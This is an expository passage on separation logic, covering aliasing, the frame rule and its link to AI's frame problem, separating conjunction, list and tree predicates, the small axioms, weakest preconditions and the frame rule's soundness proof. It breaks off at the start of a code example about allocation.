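# Separation logic, the frame rule and local reasoning about shared memory

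## Why shared memory is hard to reason about

Separation logic is a formal system for proving that programs meet their specifications. It extends Hoare logic, which dates from 1969, to programs that share and modify data in memory through pointers. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and several colleagues developed it around 2000. *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019) reports that it has since become the basis of many proof tools, including Infer, an analyser that was then catching thousands of bugs a month in Facebook's code. A proof in separation logic mentions only the memory that a procedure uses, and an inference rule called the frame rule carries over whatever was true of the rest. Proofs about pointers were possible before, but they were long because most of each proof dealt with what the program left unchanged.

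### Store, heap and aliasing

Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, his survey of 2002, divides the state of a program into two parts. The store maps each variable to its value. The heap maps each address in use to its contents. The store resembles the registers of a processor and the heap its main memory. A small state looks like this:

```
store   x: 37, y: 4
heap    37: 1, 38: 2
```

Here x is a pointer, since its value is an address, and [x] stands for the contents of the cell at that address, which is 1. The example comes from Reynolds's slides *An Introduction to Separation Logic* (2009), where the command x := cons(1, 2) produces this state by allocating two adjacent cells and storing the address of the first in x. The command y := [x] looks up cell 37 and sets y to 1. Then [x + 1] := 3 changes cell 38 but neither variable, and dispose(x + 1) removes cell 38 from the heap. If a command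 reads, writes or disposes of an address outside the heap, the program aborts with a memory fault.

Two pointers are aliases when they refer to the same cell:

```
store   x: 37, y: 37
heap    37: 3
```

In this state [x] := 4 also changes what the program will next read through y, although y does not occur in the command.

### Hoare triples and the rule of constancy

A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} is the claim that if P holds before the command C runs, C does not fault and Q holds if it finishes. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace the notation to Tony Hoare's article of 1969 and the idea of attaching assertions to a program back to Alan Turing in 1949. Hoare's own reading covered only the result; the condition about faults came in with the heap. Two simple triples, where x ↦ v means that address x holds v, are:

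```
{x = 5}   x := x + 1   {x = 6}
{x ↦ 3}   [x] := 4     {x ↦ 4}
```

Hoare's axiom for assignment to a variable finds what must be true before x := t by taking the assertion wanted afterwards and replacing every x with t. For the first triple, this turns x = 6 into x + 1 = 6, which is the same as x = 5. An assertion that does not contain x stays the same. This is correct as long as different variables refer to different places in memory.

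The same assumption supports a rule for whole programs, the rule of constancy:

> from {P} C {Q} infer {P ∧ F} C {Q ∧ F}, provided C modifies no variable that occurs free in F.

(Another name for it is the invariance axiom, according to a footnote in *Local Reasoning for Global Invariants, Part II* (2013).) Its use is easiest to see on the program that Hoare verified in 1969, which divides x by y and leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

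```
r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

The proof depends on a loop invariant, an assertion that holds when the loop starts and that every pass restores. Here the invariant is x = r + y·q. Apt and Olderog's version of the whole proof takes twelve lines. If a larger program runs this code while another variable, z, holds 7, the proof can be reused. The division program's text is enough to show that it can change only r and q, so one application of the rule adds z = 7 to the precondition and postcondition of the finished triple. Without the rule, the prover would have to add z = 7 to the loop invariant and redo the proof, and do the same for each further program that uses the division code. Reynolds calls the rule "vital for scalability".

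It is not sound for the heap. His counterexample is a single assignment, where x ↦ − means that address x holds some value or other:

```
from    {x ↦ −}           [x] := 4   {x ↦ 4}
infer   {x ↦ − ∧ y ↦ 3}   [x] := 4   {x ↦ 4 ∧ y ↦ 3}
```

The proviso holds because [x] := 4 modifies no variable, so x still contains the same address afterwards. But if x = y, as in the aliased state above, the cell they share changes from 3 to 4 and y ↦ 3 becomes false. Under Reynolds's exact definition of ↦, x ↦ − is true only of a heap with a single cell, so the second precondition can hold only when x and y are equal, and the conclusion fails in every state that satisfies that precondition.

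The text of a command shows which variables it can change, but not which memory cells, because that depends on the addresses the variables contain when the command runs. With aliasing, a change to one cell "may affect the values of many syntactically unrelated expressions" (the founding paper of 2001, quoted in O'Hearn 2019).

Adding x ≠ y to the precondition is enough when x and y each point to a single cell. Linked structures are harder because the number of cells in a list is not fixed in advance, and most cells have no variable pointing to them.

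### Reversing a list in place

Reynolds's standard example is a program that reverses a linked list without copying it. Each node occupies two cells. Address i holds an item, and address i + 1 holds the address of the next node, or nil at the end.

```
j := nil;            -- nothing reversed yet
while i ≠ nil do     -- repeat until no nodes are left
    k := [i + 1];    -- save the address of the next node
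    [i + 1] := j;    -- point this node at the part already reversed
    j := i;          -- the reversed part now starts at this node
    i := k           -- go on to the saved address
```

Each pass of the loop moves one node from the list at i to the front of the list at j. For a list 1, 2, 3 whose nodes are at addresses 10, 20 and 30, the run goes as follows.

| After pass | Cell written | i | j | List from i | List from j |
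|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | nil | 1, 2, 3 | empty |
| 1 | 11 := nil | 20 | 10 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 := 10 | 30 | 20 | 3 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 31 := 20 | nil | 30 | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Let list α i mean that i is the start of a list containing the sequence α. Reynolds defines it by induction. For the empty sequence, i is nil. For a sequence that begins with a and continues with α, the node at i contains a and an address j, and list α j holds. Writing α† for the reverse of α, α₀ for the original sequence and a dot for joining two sequences, the obvious invariant is

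> ∃α, β. list α i ∧ list β j ∧ α₀† = α†·β

Reversing the remaining elements and appending the part already reversed gives the reverse of the original list. After the first pass, α is 2, 3 and β is 1, so the right-hand side is 3, 2, 1, the reverse of 1, 2, 3.

This invariant is true on every pass of the run above, but one cannot prove it, because a proof has to show that the loop body restores the invariant from any state that satisfies it, and some of those states contain sharing. In one such state, i = 30, where the node holds 3 and nil, and j = 10, where the node holds 1 and the address 30. Both are proper lists, (3) and (1, 3), and they share the node at 30. The next pass writes 10 into cell 31. Node 30 then points to node 10, which points back to node 30, so j is the start of a cycle and represents no finite sequence.

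To exclude such states Reynolds adds a condition on reachability. Let reach(i, k) mean that following next-pointers from i, zero or more times, leads to k, and let apart(i, j) be shorthand for the condition that nil is the only value reachable from both i and j. The invariant becomes

> (∃α, β. list α i ∧ list β j ∧ α₀† = α†·β) ∧ apart(i, j)

so that the two lists have nothing in common except nil. This is adequate for a program that contains no other data. Suppose, though, that somewhere in memory there is a third list, starting at x and holding a sequence γ, which the reversal should leave alone. Nothing in the invariant rules out that x shares nodes with i or j, and if it does, the reversal will damage it. The prover now needs

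> (∃α, β. list α i ∧ list β j ∧ α₀† = α†·β) ∧ apart(i, j)
> ∧ list γ x ∧ apart(x, i) ∧ apart(x, j)

The program has not changed, but three of the five conditions in its invariant now concern a list that it never reads. If all the lists in memory must be separate, every pair needs its own guarantee, so two lists need one, three lists need three, and ten lists need 45. The proof must also re-establish these conditions on each pass, which is more work than stating them. The assignment [i + 1] := j redirects a pointer, which changes what is reachable from i. Because reachability depends on paths of any length, the prover has to argue by induction that the new paths still do not reach x. A caller with a tree in place of the third list would need a different invariant and a new proof. Reynolds points out that this is the easy case, in which the specification forbids all sharing.

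The same problem arises sooner with recursive procedures. In *Scalable Specification and Reasoning*, O'Hearn considers a procedure that frees a binary tree by calling itself on the left subtree, then on the right subtree, and then freeing the root. A natural first specification is that every node reachable from the root beforehand is unallocated afterwards. To verify the body, one assumes this specification for the two recursive calls. But the specification doesn't cover cells outside the tree passed to each call, so the prover cannot rule out that the first call has altered the right subtree, perhaps by creating a cycle in it. The second call requires a tree, so the proof cannot continue. O'Hearn fixes the specification by adding that any allocated cell not reachable from the root keeps its contents and that any unallocated cell stays unallocated. He believes the result is strong enough,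 though he never attempted the proof, which he expected to be complex. His main objection is that the added clauses have nothing to do with how the procedure works.

### The frame problem

Clauses of this kind are called frame axioms, a term from early artificial intelligence. Researchers in that field wanted to describe the effects of actions in formal logic, so that a machine could work out what would be true after a sequence of actions. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two formulae: an object has colour c after one paints it c, and it has position p after one moves it to p. A red object is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The formulae imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rules out that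 moving an object changes its colour.

Two frame axioms supply the missing information by stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N such axioms. With 20 actions and 50 properties, that is close to a thousand, nearly all of them too obvious for anyone to want to write down.

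The researchers wanted a general default, the "common sense law of inertia", by which a property persists unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express a default with an open-ended set of exceptions, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving an object, which normally leaves its colour unchanged, but not if the object is moved into a pot of paint. The field worked on logics that allow conclusions to be retracted through the 1980s and 1990s, and according to the encyclopedia the technical problem is now more or less solved.

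Writing through x usually leaves y's cell unchanged, but not when x and y are aliases, and the write command doesn't show whether they are. In programs without pointers, a list of the variables that may change is enough to supply the frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged. This is why the rule of constancy works. With pointers, as O'Hearn observes, the locations that change often have no variable that names them directly. He named the frame rule after the frame problem in artificial intelligence. The rule replaces ∧ in the rule of constancy with the separating conjunction, which makes the absence of sharing part of the precondition, so the rule is not a default and needs no logic of exceptions.

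### Origins of the logic

The idea behind that connective goes back to Rod Burstall, who reasoned about data structures in 1972 using what he called a "distinct nonrepeating tree system". Reynolds made the idea explicit in lectures in autumn 1999 and built it into an extension of Hoare logic that, by his own account, was flawed. Soon afterwards, Reynolds found a sound version, as did Ishtiaq and O'Hearn independently. Ishtiaq and O'Hearn also recognised it as an instance of the logic of bunched implications, a general logic of resources that O'Hearn and David Pym had published in 1999.

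This first version was intuitionistic, which here means that an assertion true of some portion of memory stays true of any larger portion. Assertions therefore could not express that a cell is absent, so the logic could not handle programs that free memory explicitly. Reynolds had assumed a garbage collector, which reclaims unused cells automatically. In 2001, Ishtiaq and O'Hearn gave a classical version without the restriction, and Reynolds extended the logic to arithmetic on addresses.

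O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang then put these pieces together. Their abstract for a talk at Cambridge, *Local Reasoning about Shared Mutable Data Structure*, describes "a rule for introducing frame axioms", with which one can infer automatically that memory a program does not access keeps its properties. According to O'Hearn (2019), the logic for sequential programs reached maturity in their joint paper of 2001. That paper also contains his principle of local reasoning: to understand a program, one should be able to confine specification and proof to the cells the program accesses, and the "value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged".

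## Describing disjoint parts of memory

Separation logic adds four kinds of assertion to ordinary predicate logic. Each is true or false of a store together with a heap, which can be any portion of the program's memory. O'Hearn calls such a portion a heaplet. The definitions here follow O'Hearn's *A Primer on Separation Logic (and Automatic Program Verification and Analysis)* (2012).

| Assertion | When it is true |
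|---|---|
| emp | The heap has no cells. |
| x ↦ v | The heap has exactly one cell, its address is x, and it contains v. |
| P * Q | The heap splits into two parts with no address in common, with P true of one and Q true of the other. |
| P −* Q | Whenever one adds to the heap a separate heap of which P is true, Q is true of the result. |

The usual way to read P * Q aloud is "P and separately Q". The connective −* is the separating implication, or "magic wand". In symbols, with s for the store, h for the heap, h₀ ⊥ h₁ for two heaps with no address in common, and h₀ · h₁ for their union:

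```
P * Q   is true of (s, h) when there are h₀ ⊥ h₁ with h = h₀ · h₁,
        P true of (s, h₀) and Q true of (s, h₁)
P −* Q  is true of (s, h) when, for every h′ ⊥ h with P true of (s, h′),
        Q is true of (s, h · h′)
```

O'Hearn's example is a pair of cells that point to each other:

```
store   x: 10, y: 42
heap    10: 42, 42: 10
```

The table evaluates five assertions on this heap and on the smaller heaps that one gets by removing cells from it.

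| Assertion | Both cells | Cell 10 only | Cell 42 only | No cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emp | false | false | false | true |
| x ↦ y | false | true | false | false |
| x ↦ y * y ↦ x | true | false | false | false |
| x ↦ y ∧ y ↦ x | false | false | false | false |
| (x ↦ y) −* (x ↦ y * y ↦ x) | true | true | true | false |

The second row is false of the full heap because ↦ requires a heap with a single cell. The assertion x ↪ y, short for x ↦ y * true, allows other cells.

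The assertion in the last row is true for a heap that contains only cell 42, because the only heap that satisfies x ↦ y is cell 10 with contents 42, and adding it restores the original pair. The assertion is also true for any heap that already has a cell at 10, since no separate heap can then satisfy x ↦ y and there is nothing to check. It is false for the empty heap, because the addition produces cell 10 without cell 42.

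The connective * splits the heap but not the store. In the heap with only cell 10, y still has the value 42, although that heap has no cell at address 42. An equation between variables does not depend on the heap, so (x = y) * (x = y) means the same as x = y. O'Hearn notes that this often confuses beginners.

### Separation and ordinary conjunction

P ∧ Q requires P and Q to be true of the same heap, so x ↦ 1 ∧ x ↦ 1 is equivalent to x ↦ 1. But x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1 is always false, because cell x cannot be in both disjoint parts of the heap. For the same reason, x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 2 implies x ≠ y, so we don't need to write the inequality separately.

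An assertion and its negation can both hold when separating conjunction joins them. The assertion x ↦ 1 ∧ ¬(x ↦ 1) is a contradiction, but Reynolds lists x ↦ 1 * ¬(x ↦ 1) as true of every heap in which x contains 1. Such a heap can be split into one part consisting of cell x and another part that satisfies the negation because it has no cell at x.

Some familiar laws carry over. The order and grouping of the parts do not matter, and P * emp is equivalent to P. Two other laws of ordinary conjunction fail, and O'Hearn (2009), in *Tutorial*, gives a counterexample to each:

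```
P ⇒ P * P    fails:  10 ↦ 3 does not imply 10 ↦ 3 * 10 ↦ 3
P * Q ⇒ P    fails:  10 ↦ 3 * 42 ↦ 5 does not imply 10 ↦ 3
```

Separating conjunction does not in general obey contraction, the law that P implies P ∗ P, or weakening, the law that P ∗ Q implies P. Contraction fails because a heap with one cell cannot be split into two disjoint heaps that both contain that cell. Weakening fails because a heap with two cells does not satisfy an assertion that describes a heap with exactly one. Logics that restrict such rules are called substructural.

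Both failures make sense if an assertion stands for the cells themselves, as a resource, and not only for a fact about them. One can use a fact twice or forget it without harm, but contraction would turn one cell into two, and weakening would let a proof discard a cell that the program never freed. Without weakening, a postcondition of emp means that none of the cells in the precondition are left. The early intuitionistic version could not express this because it kept weakening. O'Hearn (2019) describes a later reading, from proofs about concurrent programs, in which emp means "I own nothing" and other processes may still have cells.

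Reynolds points out that separation logic is not a version of linear logic, another logic of resources. In linear logic, the resource implication P −* Q always implies the ordinary P ⇒ Q, but in separation logic it does not always do so. If x ↦ 1 is true of the current heap, then (x ↦ 1) ⇒ false is false, but (x ↦ 1) −* false is true because no disjoint heap can contain x.

### Lists and trees

With * in the definition of a list, the nodes of the list cannot overlap. Let i ↦ a, j abbreviate i ↦ a * i + 1 ↦ j, which describes a node of two adjacent cells. Then, writing ε for the empty sequence:

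```
list ε i      is   emp ∧ i = nil
list (a·α) i  is   ∃j. i ↦ a, j * list α j
```

For a list 1, 2 with nodes at addresses 10 and 20, the definition unfolds to

> 10 ↦ 1 * 11 ↦ 20 * 20 ↦ 2 * 21 ↦ nil

Each node has its own cells, so the list cannot contain a cycle. The definition uses emp for the empty list, so list α i is true only of a heap that contains the list's cells and no others.

The invariant of the list-reversal program now fits on one line:

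> ∃α, β. (list α i * list β j) ∧ α₀† = α†·β

The assertion list α i * list β j is false if the two lists share a node, so the reachability condition apart(i, j) is no longer needed. To include a third list, one adds * list γ x. Ten separate lists take nine uses of *, whereas the older style needed 45 conditions, one for each pair.

The proof that the loop body restores the invariant is also short. When i is not nil, the list at i has a first item a, followed by some sequence α. Reynolds's proof, slightly condensed, goes:

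```
{list (a·α) i * list β j}
{∃n. i ↦ a, n * list α n * list β j}     -- unfold the first list
k := [i + 1];
{i ↦ a, k * list α k * list β j}
[i + 1] := j;
{i ↦ a, j * list α k * list β j}         -- only this node changes
{list α k * list (a·β) i}                -- fold it into the second list
j := i; i := k
{list α i * list (a·β) j}
```

The equation between the sequences still holds, since (a·α)†·β and α†·(a·β) are the same sequence. The write changes one part of the assertion and leaves the two lists beside it unchanged, so the proof no longer needs an induction over paths.

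Proofs about programs that stop partway along a list need a predicate for part of a list. Reynolds generalises the definition to list α (i, k), which describes a segment that starts at i and ends with a pointer to k. The clause for the empty segment is emp ∧ i = k, and the other clause only gains the extra argument. In O'Hearn's example, a program appends one list to another by moving a pointer t to the last node of the first list. Its loop invariant uses * to join a segment from x to t, the node at t, and the list that follows.

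Trees have a similar definition. In O'Hearn's version an atom is a value that is not an address, and it represents a leaf:

```
tree(p)  is   emp                                   if p is an atom
              ∃l, r. p ↦ l, r * tree(l) * tree(r)   otherwise
```

The first * prevents a subtree from pointing back to the root, and the second prevents the two subtrees from sharing nodes. The procedure that frees a tree now has the specification {tree(p)} DispTree(p) {emp}, with no clauses about the rest of memory.

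This predicate describes the shape of a tree but not its contents. A procedure that copies a tree could meet the specification {tree(p)} q := CopyTree(p) {tree(p) * tree(q)} even if it rearranged the tree. To rule this out, O'Hearn adds an argument τ for the abstract tree that the cells represent and requires tree(p, τ) * tree(q, τ) afterwards.

If sharing is allowed, * is too strong. Reynolds describes directed acyclic graphs, in which two branches may lead to the same node, with this predicate:

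```
dag a i          is   i = a                                     (a is an atom)
dag (τ₁·τ₂) i    is   ∃j, k. i ↦ j, k * (dag τ₁ j ∧ dag τ₂ k)
```

The root is still separate, but ∧ allows the two branches to overlap. The atom clause omits emp so that dag is true of a heap with extra cells. Otherwise both branches would have to consist of exactly the same cells. Because the branches can overlap, a change to one may affect the other, and a proof has to account for that. O'Hearn warns that proofs about graphs with a lot of sharing can still be complicated.

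### Axioms for a single cell

The heap commands have one axiom each. O'Hearn and his colleagues call these the small axioms, because each describes only the memory that the command accesses. In simplified form:

```
write      {x ↦ −}   [x] := v       {x ↦ v}
read       {x ↦ v}   y := [x]       {y = v ∧ x ↦ v}
allocate   {emp}     x := cons(v)   {x ↦ v}
free       {x ↦ −}   dispose(x)     {emp}
```

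In the axiom for reading, y is different from x and does not occur in v. In the one for allocation, x does not occur in v. The general axioms drop these restrictions by giving the variable's old value a name. For instance, i := [i + 1] moves i to the next node of a list, so the address i + 1 means something different after the command. With m for the old value of i, the triple is

> {i = m ∧ i + 1 ↦ n} i := [i + 1] {i = n ∧ m + 1 ↦ n}

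The precondition x ↦ − guarantees that the cell exists, so the command cannot fault. A second dispose(x) right after the first has no proof, because the first leaves emp and the second needs x ↦ −. The precondition emp for an allocation means that the command needs no existing cell, not that the computer's memory is empty.

The axioms also simplify real memory management. O'Hearn notes that they permit a program to free one cell from the middle of a block, whereas C requires it to free the whole block. The axioms assume that allocation always succeeds. According to O'Hearn (2019), analysers such as Infer weaken the postcondition for C's allocation function so that x may also be 0.

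Two writes are enough to build the pair of cells from the start of this section:

```
{x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0}
[x] := y;
{x ↦ y * y ↦ 0}
[y] := x
{x ↦ y * y ↦ x}
```

The proof of each write uses the axiom for one cell, and the frame rule preserves the assertion about the other cell. These commands read, write or free one cell at a time, so an axiom about that cell describes the command completely, and the frame rule extends the result to larger heaps. The exception is allocating a block, whose axiom lists the block's cells joined by *.

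In his doctoral thesis, Hongseok Yang proved a completeness theorem for the small axioms, which O'Hearn reports people often suspect are too simple when they first see them. Every true triple about one of these commands follows from that command's small axiom by the frame rule, Hoare's rule of consequence (which strengthens preconditions and weakens postconditions), and two rules for quantifying and renaming variables. The theorem assumes that one can decide which assertions imply which others, which is a strong assumption because the assertions can contain arithmetic.

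### The weakest precondition of a write

The separating implication makes it possible to reason backwards from a desired result. The weakest precondition of a command for a postcondition Q is the assertion that is true of exactly those states from which the command cannot fault and will make Q true if it finishes. For an assignment to a variable, Hoare's axiom finds it by substitution. Substitution does not work for [x] := v, because Q may describe the cell at x under another name. The weakest precondition of the write is

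> (x ↦ −) * ((x ↦ v) −* Q)

The first part means that there is a cell at x, whatever it contains. The second means that Q would be true if a cell at x containing v were added to the rest of the heap. Removing the old cell and adding the new one has the same effect as the write.

Suppose the two cells in the last write of the program above exchange roles, so that cell 10 contains 0, cell 42 contains 10, and the program is about to run [x] := y. The desired result is x ↦ y * y ↦ x. Cell 10 satisfies x ↦ −, and the earlier table shows that the rest of the heap, cell 42, satisfies (x ↦ y) −* (x ↦ y * y ↦ x). So the write produces the desired result.

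The formula also handles aliasing. Suppose y should contain 3 after [x] := 4, so that Q is y ↪ 3. If x = y, putting the cell back with 4 in it makes Q false. If x ≠ y, the new cell doesn't affect y, so y must already contain 3. The weakest precondition therefore holds exactly when there is a cell at x, x ≠ y, and y contains 3.

It follows from the small axiom in two steps:

```
{x ↦ −}                       [x] := v   {x ↦ v}                      small axiom
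{(x ↦ −) * ((x ↦ v) −* Q)}    [x] := v   {(x ↦ v) * ((x ↦ v) −* Q)}   frame rule
{(x ↦ −) * ((x ↦ v) −* Q)}    [x] := v   {Q}                          consequence
```

The last step uses the law P * (P −* Q) ⇒ Q, a counterpart of the ordinary inference from P and P ⇒ Q to Q. Since Q can be any postcondition, the axiom about a single cell covers everything one can prove about a write. Freeing the cell at x has a simpler weakest precondition, (x ↦ −) * Q. For x := cons(v), where x does not occur in v, the weakest precondition is ∀n. (n ↦ v) −* Q[n/x]. Here Q[n/x] is Q with n in place of x, and the quantifier ∀n is needed because Q must hold whichever free address the allocator picks.

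The drawback of −* is that it is hard to check mechanically. Its definition covers every separate heap that satisfies P, and there can be infinitely many, as Jipsen and Litak (2017), in *An Algebraic Glimpse at Bunched Implications and Separation Logic*, point out. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to eliminate it. De Boer, Hiep and de Gouw (2023), in *Dynamic Separation Logic*, compute the weakest precondition of a write without it, by working through the structure of Q. Where Q contains y ↪ w, their rule splits into two cases:

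> (x = y ∧ w = v) ∨ (x ≠ y ∧ y ↪ w)

If Q contains P * R, the rules need one case where the updated cell lies in P's part of memory and another where it lies in R's. The soundness and completeness of the rules were checked with the proof assistant Coq. The drawback is that case distinctions about aliasing return, and they multiply with the number of parts in Q. According to O'Hearn (2019), many papers on separation logic avoid −*, often on the grounds that only programs with significant sharing need it. Iris, a more recent separation logic for concurrent programs, uses it routinely.

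## The frame rule and its proof

The frame rule extends a triple about one part of memory to a larger part:

> from {P} C {Q} infer {P * F} C {Q * F}, provided C modifies no variable that occurs free in F.

The assertion F is the frame, and it can be any assertion that meets the proviso. For the write that refuted the rule of constancy, the frame rule gives

```
from    {x ↦ −}           [x] := 4   {x ↦ 4}
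infer   {x ↦ − * y ↦ 3}   [x] := 4   {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 3}
```

The new precondition implies x ≠ y, so the aliased state is no longer a counterexample.

The proviso concerns variables, not heap cells. In Reynolds's language the commands x := t, x := [t] and x := cons(t) modify x, whereas [x] := t and dispose(x) modify no variable, since they change only the heap. Without the proviso, one could make this inference:

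```
from    {x ↦ 3}           y := [x]   {y = 3 ∧ x ↦ 3}
infer   {x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 5}   y := [x]   {(y = 3 ∧ x ↦ 3) * y ↦ 5}    -- wrong
```

Suppose y is 42 beforehand, so that cell 42 contains 5. The command does not change cell 42, but afterwards y is 3 and y ↦ 5 is false. The prover can keep the fact that cell 42 contains 5 by using another variable z for the address 42 and taking z ↦ 5 as the frame.

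O'Hearn calls such conditions inelegant and traces them to Hoare logic, which treats a variable as both a name and a piece of storage that assignments change. Most programming languages distinguish the two, and he notes that proof tools for C and Java do not need the condition. O'Hearn (2019) mentions in a footnote that one can also remove it from the logic itself by using a version of * that separates variables as well as heap cells.

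### Tight triples

The frame rule lets us infer from the triple {P} C {Q} that C leaves the memory outside P unchanged, even though the triple does not describe that memory. This is possible because the triple is true only if C never faults when run from a state that satisfies P.

O'Hearn illustrates the effect with an unknown command C about which we know only that

> {10 ↦ −} C {10 ↦ 25}

Could C change cell 11? To do so it would have to access cell 11. But one of the states that satisfy the precondition is a heap that consists of cell 10 alone, and from that state an access to cell 11 is a fault. The triple would then be false. So C does not change cell 11, and it follows that

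> {10 ↦ − * 11 ↦ 4} C {10 ↦ 25 * 11 ↦ 4}

The argument would fail if triples ignored faults. Let C be the program [10] := 25; [11] := 0. On a heap with only cell 10, C faults and never reaches a final state, so the postcondition would hold trivially and the first triple would count as true. On a heap that also has cell 11, C finishes and overwrites the 4 in that cell with 0.

A triple with this property is called tight. Reynolds's definition requires the precondition to describe as allocated every cell in the command's footprint, except those the command allocates itself. He uses "locality" to mean that the precondition describes only cells in the footprint. The triple about cells 10 and 11 is tight but not local if C only writes to cell 10. The frame rule lets a prover derive the larger triples needed for a surrounding program from local ones.

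Tony Hoare and Niklaus Wirth had already used triples that exclude faults in their 1973 axioms for the programming language Pascal, as a way to guarantee that verified programs avoid errors. According to O'Hearn, researchers realised only much later that such triples also determine what stays unchanged. He compares this to the way programmers describe code. Java's documentation for copying a list describes the copying, and readers take it for granted that nothing else changes. The fact about cell 11 does not depend on separating conjunction either, since one can state it with ∧ and ↪:

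> {10 ↪ − ∧ 11 ↪ 4} C {10 ↪ 25 ∧ 11 ↪ 4}

Separation logic makes the frame rule convenient to use. The fault does not have to be a real memory error. In a logic for Java, which has no dangling pointers, accessing memory that the proof does not own can count as a fault.

### Two properties of execution

The argument about cell 11 assumes that the command C behaves like a real program. O'Hearn describes an imaginary command that sets the only cell to 25 if the heap has one cell, and otherwise sets every cell to 50. It never faults, and it satisfies {10 ↦ −} C {10 ↦ 25}, but it changes cell 11 whenever the heap contains that cell. Nobody could write this command in the C language, but the definition of a triple does not exclude it. Whether the frame rule is sound therefore depends on the programming language as well as on the meaning of triples.

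Yang and O'Hearn proved that the rule is sound in *A Semantic Basis for Local Reasoning* (2002). Their proof relies on two properties of commands. Let h₀ be a small heap and h₁ a separate heap of extra cells.

- **Safety monotonicity.** If C cannot fault from (s, h₀), it cannot fault from (s, h₀ · h₁).
- **Frame property.** Suppose C cannot fault from (s, h₀). If a run from (s, h₀ · h₁) ends in (s′, h′), then h′ = h₀′ · h₁ for some heap h₀′, and some run from (s, h₀) ends in (s′, h₀′).

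In other words, extra memory never makes a safe program crash, and every run with extra memory corresponds to a run without it.

The commands of Reynolds's language have both properties. Reading, writing or freeing a cell in h₀ has the same effect whether or not h₁ is present. An allocation uses addresses that are free in h₀ · h₁. These are also free in h₀, so the command could have allocated the same addresses on the small heap. Conditionals and loops preserve both properties because their tests depend only on the store.

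The frame property does not hold in the other direction. A run that starts from an empty heap may allocate address 11, but if cell 11 is among the extra cells, no run on the larger heap can do so. This does not affect the frame rule, because its conclusion is about runs on the larger heap. Reynolds adds the property that if C can run forever on the larger heap, then on the small heap it can either fault or run forever. The frame rule then also holds for triples that guarantee termination.

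Small changes to a language can destroy these properties. Jensen (2014), in *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic*, gives the example of a command that tests whether an address is in use, which breaks safety monotonicity. A program could use this command to do nothing if address 11 is unused, and otherwise free cell 11 twice. The program is safe on a heap with only cell 10, but faults if cell 11 is added.

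Finite memory has a similar effect. Reynolds assumes infinitely many addresses, with free blocks of every length always available, so allocation never fails. Armas (2011), in *Separation Logic Reasoning for Resources with Arity*, studies memory with a fixed number of addresses, where an allocation faults if none is free. Extra cells can then use up the last free addresses and turn a safe run into a faulting one. Armas solves this by including in each state a number of reserved but unused cells. An allocation requires at least one of them, and adding a frame does not reduce their number, so both properties hold again.

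This version can allocate only one cell at a time. For blocks of adjacent cells, the state has to record the sizes of the reserved gaps, which is much more complicated. Armas also tried reserving particular addresses instead of a number of cells, but the usual frame property then failed.

### The soundness proof

Given the two properties, Reynolds's proof is short. Assume that {P} C {Q} is true and that C modifies no variable that occurs free in F. Take any state (s, h) that satisfies P * F.

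1. By the definition of *, the heap h splits into disjoint heaps h₀ and h₁, with P true of (s, h₀) and F true of (s, h₁).
2. Since {P} C {Q} is true, C cannot fault from (s, h₀). By safety monotonicity, it cannot fault from (s, h) either.
3. Suppose a run from (s, h) ends in (s′, h′). By the frame property, h′ = h₀′ · h₁, and some run from (s, h₀) ends in (s′, h₀′).
4. Since {P} C {Q} is true, Q is true of (s′, h₀′).
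5. The stores s and s′ agree on every variable that C does not modify, and these include all the free variables of F. Since F is true of (s, h₁), it is also true of (s′, h₁).
6. So h′ splits into h₀′, where Q is true, and h₁, where F is true. Therefore Q * F is true of (s′, h′).

Step 2 shows that C does not fault, and step 6 shows that every final state satisfies the postcondition. These are the two conditions for {P * F} C {Q * F}. For the write [x] := 4 with the frame y ↦ 3, the heaps might be:

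```
store    x: 37, y: 38
before   h₀  = 37: 1     h₁ = 38: 3
after    h₀′ = 37: 4     h₁ = 38: 3
```

The proof does not depend on the structure of C, P, Q or F, so checking the two properties once for the programming language establishes the frame rule for every program and every assertion about the heap.

Armas describes the two properties as both necessary and sufficient. To see why they are necessary, let P describe exactly the store s and heap h₀, let F describe exactly the cells of h₁, and let Q describe exactly the states in which C can finish from (s, h₀). If C is safe from (s, h₀), then {P} C {Q} is true. The frame rule then implies that C is safe from (s, h₀ · h₁) and that each final heap combines h₁ with a heap that C can produce from (s, h₀). This argument assumes that assertions can describe individual states and that triples are defined as above. Jensen notes that a logic can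 have the frame rule without the frame property, so such a logic must depart from one of these assumptions.

### Why the choice of address must be open

An allocator that always takes the lowest free address lacks the frame property. Suppose addresses start at 10. Running x := cons(0) on the empty heap sets x to 10. If cell 10 is already in use, the command sets x to 11. No run on the empty heap ends with x = 11, so the run on the larger heap has no counterpart on the empty one.

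With this allocator, the frame rule leads from a true triple to a false one:

```
from    {emp}      x := cons(0)   {x = 10 ∧ x ↦ 0}
infer   {10 ↦ 5}   x := cons(0)   {(x = 10 ∧ x ↦ 0) * 10 ↦ 5}
```

The last postcondition requires two separate cells at address 10, so no state satisfies it. Yet the command finishes normally, with x = 11. The allocator's result depends on which addresses the frame occupies, even though the allocator reads no cell in the frame.

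Reynolds avoids the problem with a semantics in which x := cons(0) can return any free address. The run that returns 11 is then also possible from the empty heap, which restores the frame property. The triple with x = 10 in its postcondition is no longer true, because a triple must hold for every run and some runs return other addresses. The triple {emp} x := cons(0) {x ↦ 0} still holds, and the frame rule can safely extend it.

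Real allocators are often deterministic, but the proofs still apply to them. If a triple holds for every address the allocator might return, it holds for the one a particular allocator returns. Jensen describes it as common practice to choose a semantics that makes the logic easier to justify, on the understanding that anything proved with it also holds for the more natural semantics of the language.

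The price is that a proof cannot rely on where the allocator puts things. In particular, two cells from separate allocations may or may not be adjacent. Reynolds gives a program that tries to combine two such cells into a block, and it has to consider each possibility:

```
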